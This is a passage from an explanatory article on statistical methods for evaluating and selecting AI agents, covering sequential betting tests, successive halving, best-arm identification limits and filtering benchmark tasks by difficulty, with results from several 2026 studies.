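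If the two agents are equally good, each bet is fair and the average stake stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, a stake that is never negative and averages 1 under fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The chance of accepting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent is therefore at most 5%, even if the developer checks the result after every task and stops at the first success. Checking and stopping this way would invalidate McNemar's test.

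PACE's guarantee applies to each candidate separately. If ten equally good candidates each had the full 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 40% of the time. *TAME* (2026) describes a method, SGM, that limits the chance of accepting any harmful candidate over the whole search by dividing a fixed error allowance among the rounds. PACE's guarantee also requires that the tasks haven't already influenced the choice of candidate. ZayxShawn acknowledges that reusing tasks between rounds falls outside the theory and relies on the experiments to show that it does little harm. Hu and Tang point out that reusing the tasks, or using them to pick the best of several candidates before the test, removes the guarantee.

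On 20 tasks, PACE would almost never accept a small improvement. It requires eight wins without a loss, a 40-point lead, while the exact McNemar test requires a 30-point lead. If 20% of tasks are discordant, agents A (50%) and B (55%) differ on only four tasks on average. Even if B won all four, the stake would reach only 5.1, which is too low for PACE to accept B.

Adding tasks doesn't solve the problem quickly, because betting half the stake is too much when the gap is small. The stake tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the discordant tasks, but B wins only 62.5%. Betting a quarter would suit this gap better, but the typical stake would still take about 470 tasks to reach 20. In ZayxShawn's own test with a smaller improvement, PACE gained 14 points of accuracy and "keep if higher" gained 18.

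Most of these results come from only three to five searches per setting, and the models answered questions without using tools. The 120 problems used to check each change are also too few to identify small improvements reliably.

Hu and Tang tested whether stricter rules lead to better agents by the end of a search. They fixed their hypotheses in advance and ran eight searches in each of four settings, again with small Qwen models. None of the three rules they compared outperformed "keep if higher". An exact McNemar test did much worse on TREC, a question-sorting task, where the improvement was 7.4 points smaller with one model and 12.3 points smaller with another. PACE was not among the three rules. Still, the result shows that preventing false acceptances can do more harm than good when large improvements are available.

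### Do the gains last?

Some of the gains are real, especially when the starting agent is poor. In Hu and Tang's study, the starting instruction was a single sentence, and the first rewrite was usually an improvement. Loops that selected on 16 TREC questions improved accuracy on separate questions by about 14 points, and loops that selected on 256 improved it by 20 to 24 points. Across all the settings, the final agent scored higher on the selection questions than on separate ones, by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

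Hu and Tang got different results when they gave a newer model a good instruction to start with. In four searches on each of two tasks, the average gains measured with 16 questions were 12.5 and 14.1 points, but accuracy on separate questions changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. With 256 questions, the measured gains were 5.4 and 3.3 points, and accuracy on separate questions rose by 4.3 and 1.8 points. An agent that already works well therefore needs a larger set, as it does in a single comparison.

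Wei, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scale and Selection*, found a similar effect of set size with a more complex agent, which controlled a simulated robot arm through a web page. They ran four searches of 30 rounds with the "keep if higher" rule, using a different number of fixed cases in each. They then tested the final agents on 100 runs of other tasks, on which the starting agent had succeeded 51% of the time:

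| Cases used for selection | Score on those cases, start and end | Changes accepted | Success on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% → 40% | 1 | 47% |
| 10 | 30% → 70% | 3 | 54% |
| 20 | 40% → 55% | 2 | 51% |
| 100 | 41% → 60% | 8 | 67% |

With 20 cases, a 15-point gain on the selection set came with no improvement on other cases. There was only one search of each size, and a score over 100 runs has a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the first three results are indistinguishable. The 16-point gain in the last row is probably real. Selecting changes by a noisy score was still better than accepting them all, since a loop that accepted every change fell from 40% to 15% on its own 20 cases.

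In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 searches using validation sets of about 20 tasks and GPT-5.4, a much stronger model than those in the PACE experiments. The searches covered four search methods, two starting agents and two benchmarks. The researchers later ran the starting and final agents eight times on every task. Eleven of the 16 final agents had a higher average than their starting agents, and changes across all 16 ranged from −2.2 to +6.6 points. On tasks not used in the search, ten of the 16 improved. This is weak evidence of a general benefit, because there would be a 23% chance of at least ten improving even if the searches had no effect.

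The clearest evidence that gains can carry over to other tasks comes from *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026). Its loop first measures how much the unchanged agent's score varies, then rejects candidates that fall below the best score so far by more than this amount. It also rejects changes that mention particular tasks and limits how much a candidate may add to the running cost. On the 120 legal tasks used for selection, the agent improved only from 89.4% to 90.5%, but its average on three other workplace benchmarks rose from 39.7% to 43.6%. Without these restrictions, the loop reached 92.8% on the legal tasks but only 40.3% on the other benchmarks, so a developer comparing the two loops by their gains on the selection tasks would have chosen the one that did worse elsewhere.

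Some gains that do survive have little to do with better design. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) analysed 21 cases in which a search had significantly raised the score on its own tasks. Much of the improvement came either from fitting those tasks or from letting the agent do more computation on each one. In Zeng and colleagues' study, two search methods produced lasting gains for a simple reason. They improved two models by 16 to 32 points on ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. The starting agent had kept only the last two steps of its history, and changing that one setting raised the score by 29 points. An improvement of that size is easy to find with 20 tasks.

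Tasks that played no part in the selection show how much of a loop's gain is real, as they do for the winner of a single evaluation. Hu and Tang scored the starting and final versions on 64 questions the loop had never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the budget for evaluating candidates, and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still too large to confirm a gain of 5 points.

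## Can the best agent be found with fewer runs?

A developer who gives every agent the same number of tasks can use most of the runs on agents that have no chance of winning. Suppose eight agents each attempt their own random sample of 60 tasks, for 480 runs in total. One agent has a true accuracy of 55%, one has 50% and the other six have 20%. The six weak agents use 360 of the runs, although a few tasks each would rule most of them out. The two strong agents are harder to tell apart but get only 120 runs, and the developer picks the better one 71% of the time.

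### Successive halving with eight agents

Successive halving tests all the agents briefly, drops the worse half and repeats the process with the survivors until one is left. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, give a simple rule for dividing up the budget. Every round gets the same number of runs, and the surviving agents share them equally. With a budget of B runs, each surviving agent attempts

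B / (agents left × number of rounds)

new tasks, rounded down. The number of rounds is the number of halvings needed to get down to one agent. *FIESTA* (2019) illustrates the method with four models and 16 evaluations. After two evaluations of each model, the developer drops two models, which leaves four more evaluations for each finalist. Equal testing would have given every model four.

Eight agents need three rounds, so a budget of 480 runs provides 160 per round:

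| Round | Agents left | New tasks per agent | Total tasks per agent so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 2 | 80 | 140 |

The finalists attempt 140 tasks each instead of 60. If the developer uses all the results so far in each round, the probability of correct selection in the example rises from 71% to about 80%. Testing every agent equally would take about 1,120 runs to do as well.

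The savings come from the six weak agents, and the method is riskier without them. Suppose the best agent has 55% accuracy and all seven rivals have 50%. To survive the first round, the best agent has to finish in the top four on 20 tasks. It fails 34% of the time, compared with 50% if the developer dropped four agents at random. The best agent passes nine tasks or fewer a quarter of the time, and when it passes exactly nine, the developer eliminates it 82% of the time. Later rounds can't correct the mistake, because an eliminated agent gets no more runs.

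Successive halving can still do at least as well as equal testing despite the 34% risk of losing the best agent in the first round. Testing each of these eight agents on 60 tasks would identify the best one only about 31% of the time, and an agent that does badly on its first 20 tasks would often have lost anyway. The developer can lower the first-round risk to about 26% by giving all the agents the same tasks, if any two of them get different results on 20% of tasks. With separate samples, keeping six agents instead of four lowers the risk to about 14%, but leaves fewer runs for each of them later.

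### An experiment with real agents

Srinivasan and Menzies tested successive halving on the records they extracted from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They replayed each evaluation by revealing the result of one recorded run at a time, as the method selected it, and deducting the run's cost from a dollar budget. Runs differ greatly in cost, so their version of successive halving gives each remaining agent the same amount of money per round instead of the same number of tasks. At the end, the method recommends the agent with the highest estimated accuracy among those that appear to cost less than a set limit.

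A recommendation counted as successful if the agent really was affordable and did not differ significantly from the best affordable agent. The table shows how much spending each method needed to succeed 80% of the time. "Random tasks" means running every agent on the same randomly chosen tasks, and "medium-difficulty tasks" means favouring tasks that 30% to 70% of agents appear to pass.

| Benchmark | Successive halving | Random tasks | Medium-difficulty tasks |
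|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | $354 | $756 | $655 |
| USACO | $73 | $73 | $83 |
| CORE-Bench | $744 | $1,292 | $1,529 |
| GAIA | $1,172 | not reached | $4,175 |
| TAU-bench Airline | $156 | $235 | $219 |
| AssistantBench | $82 | $201 | $159 |
| SciCode | $25 | $25 | $25 |

Running all 34 agents on all 48 SWE-bench tasks costs $5,399.89. Successive halving needed 6.6% of that, which would pay for about three runs per agent at the average price per run.

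Three runs per agent can't reliably identify the best of 34 agents, but the target doesn't require that. On SWE-bench, choosing the leader or any of four others that cost no more counts as a success. On SciCode, the test doesn't distinguish between any two agents, so choosing any affordable agent succeeds, and the three-way tie doesn't help compare the methods.

The advantage of successive halving narrows when only the exact best agent counts. With a quarter of the full SWE-bench budget, or about $1,350, it chose the best affordable agent 60.5% of the time. The figure was 58.0% on TAU-bench Airline and 91.3% on USACO. On SWE-bench, however, the chosen agent's recorded accuracy was on average only 1.4 points below the best, which is less than one task out of 48. That is close enough for a developer who wants a good agent at a reasonable price, but not for someone who needs to announce a winner.

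The results in the table also assume that the cost of each run is known in advance. In a live evaluation it is not, because an agent may finish a task quickly or spend an hour making no progress. When Srinivasan and Menzies removed this assumption and counted a missing recommendation as a failure, successive halving was cheapest on four of the seven benchmarks. With a 10% budget on SWE-bench, it overspent every time, although only by $3.04 on average. At very small budgets it can also eliminate an expensive agent before that agent has attempted any tasks, so a developer should run every agent on a minimum number of tasks before dropping any. These results also come from replaying finished records, so the savings may not carry over to new tasks.

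### Stopping once the lead is large enough

*On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) traces the idea of dropping weak agents to a 1964 paper by Edward Paulson. Much of the early work concerned clinical trials, where every unnecessary test of a poor treatment harms a patient. *Comparisons of Sequential Procedures for Selecting the Best Binomial Population* (Hoel and Sobel, 1972) compares several procedures that decide after each result whether to continue.

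One of these procedures, by Bechhofer, Kiefer and Sobel, is easy to apply to two agents. The developer runs both on one new task at a time and stops when one leads by T tasks, where T is the smallest whole number for which

((1 − δ) / (1 + δ))^(2T) ≤ (1 − P) / P.

Here δ is the smallest accuracy gap that matters to the developer, and P is the required probability of correct selection. The left side is the odds that the leader is the worse agent, if the two agents' accuracies are δ apart and centered on 50%. For δ = 5 percentage points and P = 95%, T is 15.

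A fixed plan with the same guarantee takes 540 tasks per agent. The sequential rule averages 272 because it can stop as soon as the evidence is strong. The average falls to 75 if the agents are 20 points apart and rises to 450 if they are equally good. A single evaluation can take many more tasks than the average, so the developer can't promise a budget in advance. Like PACE, the rule lets the developer check the results after every task, because its threshold accounts for repeated checks. With only 20 tasks, waiting for a 15-task lead is pointless unless one agent is far better.

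Hoel and Sobel simulated selection among three options, requiring a 95% chance of picking the best when it leads by at least 20 points. When the best succeeded 60% of the time and the other two 40%, the Bechhofer procedure needed an average of 77 runs in total, compared with about 132 for a fixed plan. Two procedures that also eliminate options during the test, one of them Paulson's, needed 75 and 80. Elimination made little difference because both rivals were equally far behind, so no option was obviously weak. Hoel and Sobel note that elimination helps more when some options are not competitive.

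Another procedure, "play the winner", keeps testing the same option after a success and moves to the next one after a failure. It works well when the options usually succeed. When one option had a 95% success rate and two had 75%, the best version needed about 30 runs, compared with about 80 for procedures that test all the remaining options equally. With one at 60% and two at 40%, it needed 103 runs, more than those procedures did. It may therefore suit developers comparing very reliable agents, but it tests agents on different numbers of tasks, which loses some of the benefit of comparing them on the same tasks.

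### Why close agents stay expensive

Later research treats the problem as *best-arm identification*. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". Each agent is an arm with an unknown chance of success, and each run is one pull. Researchers ask how few pulls they need to identify the best arm with a given reliability, if they can use any rule to choose the next arm and decide when to stop.

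Kaufmann and colleagues prove a lower limit that applies to every such method. It depends on how much evidence a run provides. If an agent's true accuracy is p, one run provides on average

p × ln(p / r) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − r))

units of evidence that its accuracy is p and not r. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To be wrong at most 5% of the time, a method must collect at least ln(1 / (2.4 × 0.05)), or 2.12 units, against any possibility in which a different agent is the best.

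An agent with 20% accuracy is easy to rule out. Each run provides 0.258 units of evidence that its accuracy is 20% rather than 55%, so the minimum is about eight runs. For agents A (50%) and B (55%), the method must also rule out the possibility that both are near 52.5% and A is slightly ahead. Each run of either agent provides only about 0.00125 units of evidence against this, so at least 1,690 runs in total are needed. For a 2-point gap, the minimum is about 10,600. Changing the order of the runs or concentrating them on one agent can't lower these minimums.

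The fixed plan for a 5-point gap takes only 1,080 runs in total because it guarantees its result only for gaps of at least 5 points. The lower limit applies to methods that must be right 95% of the time, however small the gap. An indifference zone is useful because, without one, a method may use thousands of runs to choose between agents that no user could tell apart. The limit also assumes that each agent has its own random tasks, and a comparison on shared tasks can need fewer runs.

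Kaufmann and colleagues found that, when comparing two pass-or-fail options, testing both equally often is nearly optimal in most cases. Adaptive allocation therefore saves runs on the weak agents but saves almost none once only two agents of similar accuracy remain.

Predicting some of the results can save more runs. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) introduces PULSE, which uses older models' results to learn which questions models tend to get right or wrong together. It then predicts how each new model would answer the questions that model hasn't seen. PULSE gives the next questions to the model with the highest optimistic score, which is its estimated accuracy plus a bonus that shrinks as the model answers more questions. It also uses each new answer to correct the predictions, so that their errors don't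 bias the estimated accuracy.

In tests on thousands of exam-style questions, with the top two models 1 to 3 points apart, PULSE identified the best model 95% of the time with up to 46% fewer answers than the same search without predictions. Treating the predictions as real answers gave the worst results, worse than using no predictions. The savings also depend on a large record of older results, which a developer with 20 new tasks doesn't have. PULSE starts by testing every model on 64 questions, more than three times as many as a 20-task set contains.

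### Choosing more informative tasks

A task that every agent passes or every agent fails can't affect the ranking. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) therefore proposes running new agents only on tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed. The idea comes from item response theory, the statistics of exam design. In this theory, the information a task provides about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the task's pass rate. This product is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.21 at 30% or 70%, and 0.09 at 90%. If the gap in ability between two agents is the same on every task, a task that half of agents pass provides almost as much information about which agent is better as three tasks that 90% pass.

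On seven benchmarks, the filter removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks. Ndzomga measured how well the remaining tasks reproduced the ranking from the full benchmark, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for a random order. For comparison, random selection kept the same number of tasks, with 100 different random choices:

| Benchmark | Tasks kept | Medium-difficulty tasks | Random tasks, average | Random tasks, worst choice |
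|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 39 of 89 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| GAIA | 77 of 165 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| USACO | 81 of 307 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 20 of 50 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 27 of 50 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Online Mind2Web | 86 of 300 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| CORE-Bench | 14 of 45 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| SciCode | 4 of 65 | 0.74 | 0.36 | −0.19 |

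On the first four benchmarks, the filter was hardly better than an average random choice. Ndzomga replies that a developer makes only one random choice, which may be a bad one. That is a fair argument for the filter, although the table compares the filter's average result with the worst of many random choices. The benefit is much larger on TAU-bench, Mind2Web and CORE-Bench. SciCode has too few medium-difficulty tasks for the filter to be useful.

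A correlation of 0.92 also doesn't mean that 20 selected tasks are enough to identify the best agent. It covers 28 agents of very different quality, and most of the agreement comes from pairs that are easy to rank. In the spending comparison by Srinivasan and Menzies, where the goal was to choose one agent, favouring medium-difficulty tasks was cheaper than choosing tasks at random on four benchmarks, more expensive on two and no different on SciCode. Their version had to spend a tenth of its budget identifying the medium-difficulty tasks.

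A developer also has to test several agents on the full set before using the filter. Ndzomga suggests that five to ten agents give a usable first estimate of the pass rates, and about fifteen give a stable one. Estimates from so few agents are rough. If five agents attempt each task independently, the filter keeps 62% of the tasks that half of all agents can pass and 8% of the tasks that 90% can pass. A team avoids the extra expense if it already has results from ten earlier versions of its agent. Otherwise, producing them may cost more than the filter will ever save.

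### Do the selected tasks still rank new kinds of agents?

Filtering tasks by past pass rates can hide a new agent's improvement. Suppose a new agent solves 5% of the tasks that every earlier agent failed and otherwise performs exactly like the old one. The filter has removed those tasks, so the two agents would look equally good.

Ndzomga tested this risk first by selecting tasks without any results from one scaffold and ranking the agents that used it. In a second test, Ndzomga selected tasks using results from earlier agents and ranked later ones. The rank correlations were between 0.90 and 0.98 in both tests. The best evidence comes from Terminal-Bench, where 51 of the 101 agents arrived after the launch and brought 17 new types of scaffold. The correlation for these later agents was 0.975. However, they all arrived within three and a half months, and the other benchmarks had only two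 scaffolds each. Ndzomga warns that a sudden jump in ability can make a selection obsolete and recommends occasional runs on the full set. Srinivasan and Menzies also cite a study by Zhang, Dorner and Hardt that found random sampling hard to beat, particularly for unfamiliar systems.

The filtered tasks are also unsuitable for estimating an agent's accuracy. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of Ndzomga's method that starts with the tasks closest to a 50% pass rate, along with 14 other ways of choosing tasks, on ten agent benchmarks. With a fifth of SWE-bench Verified, the typical error in an agent's estimated success rate was 12.6 points for that version and 3.3 points for random tasks. On CORE-Bench the errors were 31.1 and 9.3 points. Srinivasan and Menzies found that tasks with pass rates of 30 to 70% also understated the cost of running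 all the SWE-bench tasks by about 20%, because agents spend more on the hardest tasks.

Asgari and colleagues got some of their best estimates by grouping tasks by features such as code repository and description length, then taking tasks from each group in turn. This method needed no past results and reduced the error on SWE-bench Verified from 3.3 to 1.8 points, but it raised the error on USACO from 4.2 to 13.8 points. Choosing tasks that a language model judged difficult gave poor estimates but was the best way to find failures, which is useful for debugging. On SWE-bench Verified, a typical agent failed 53 of 100 such tasks, compared with 27 of 100 random tasks. Asgari and colleagues did not test whether any of these methods rank agents correctly, so their results don't show which one a developer should use to find the best agent.

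Choosing tasks at random from the relevant kind of work is the safest default for a developer with a new type of agent or few past results. It gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy and doesn't depend on new agents struggling with the same tasks as old ones. Filtering tasks by past pass rates makes more sense for a series of similar agents on a stable benchmark, with the winner's accuracy then measured on a separate random sample.

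### Choosing agents and tasks as results arrive

In principle, a method could choose both the agents and the tasks as it goes, giving close competitors the tasks most likely to separate them. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) call this active evaluation in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*. In each round, a method picks one task and two agents, receives their scores and updates its ranking. The researchers compared methods on simulated data with eight agents and 50 tasks, and on scores from 57 Atari games for eight agents, including a human expert and one that played at random. None of the agents was a language model, and the scores were continuous rather than pass or fail.

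Each method was scored by its average error over 10,000 rounds, on a scale from 0 to 1, based mostly on whether it had found the top three agents. The simplest method chose everything at random and averaged each agent's scores. When the simulated tasks mostly agreed about which agents were better, its error was 0.003, the same as for a method that concentrated on promising agents. When the tasks disagreed more, the random method's error was 0.049 and the other's was 0.046. A method that favoured a small, representative group of tasks had a lower error of 0.037.

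On the Atari data, simple averaging came last with an error of 0.242. The best method, which considered only which agent scored higher on each game and not by how much, had an error of 0.019. Part of this difference comes from how Lanctot and colleagues defined the correct ranking. They had no independent ranking for Atari, so they used the one that agreed best with the order of the agents on each game. An agent that wins a few games by a huge margin can have the highest average and still rank low by this standard. The average is still the better choice for a developer who wants the agent that passes the largest share of tasks, because it estimates that share.

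Most of the methods in the study chose tasks at random and differed in how they combined the results. Lanctot and colleagues acknowledge that only a few adapted their choice of tasks, and they leave studying the benefits of doing so to future work.
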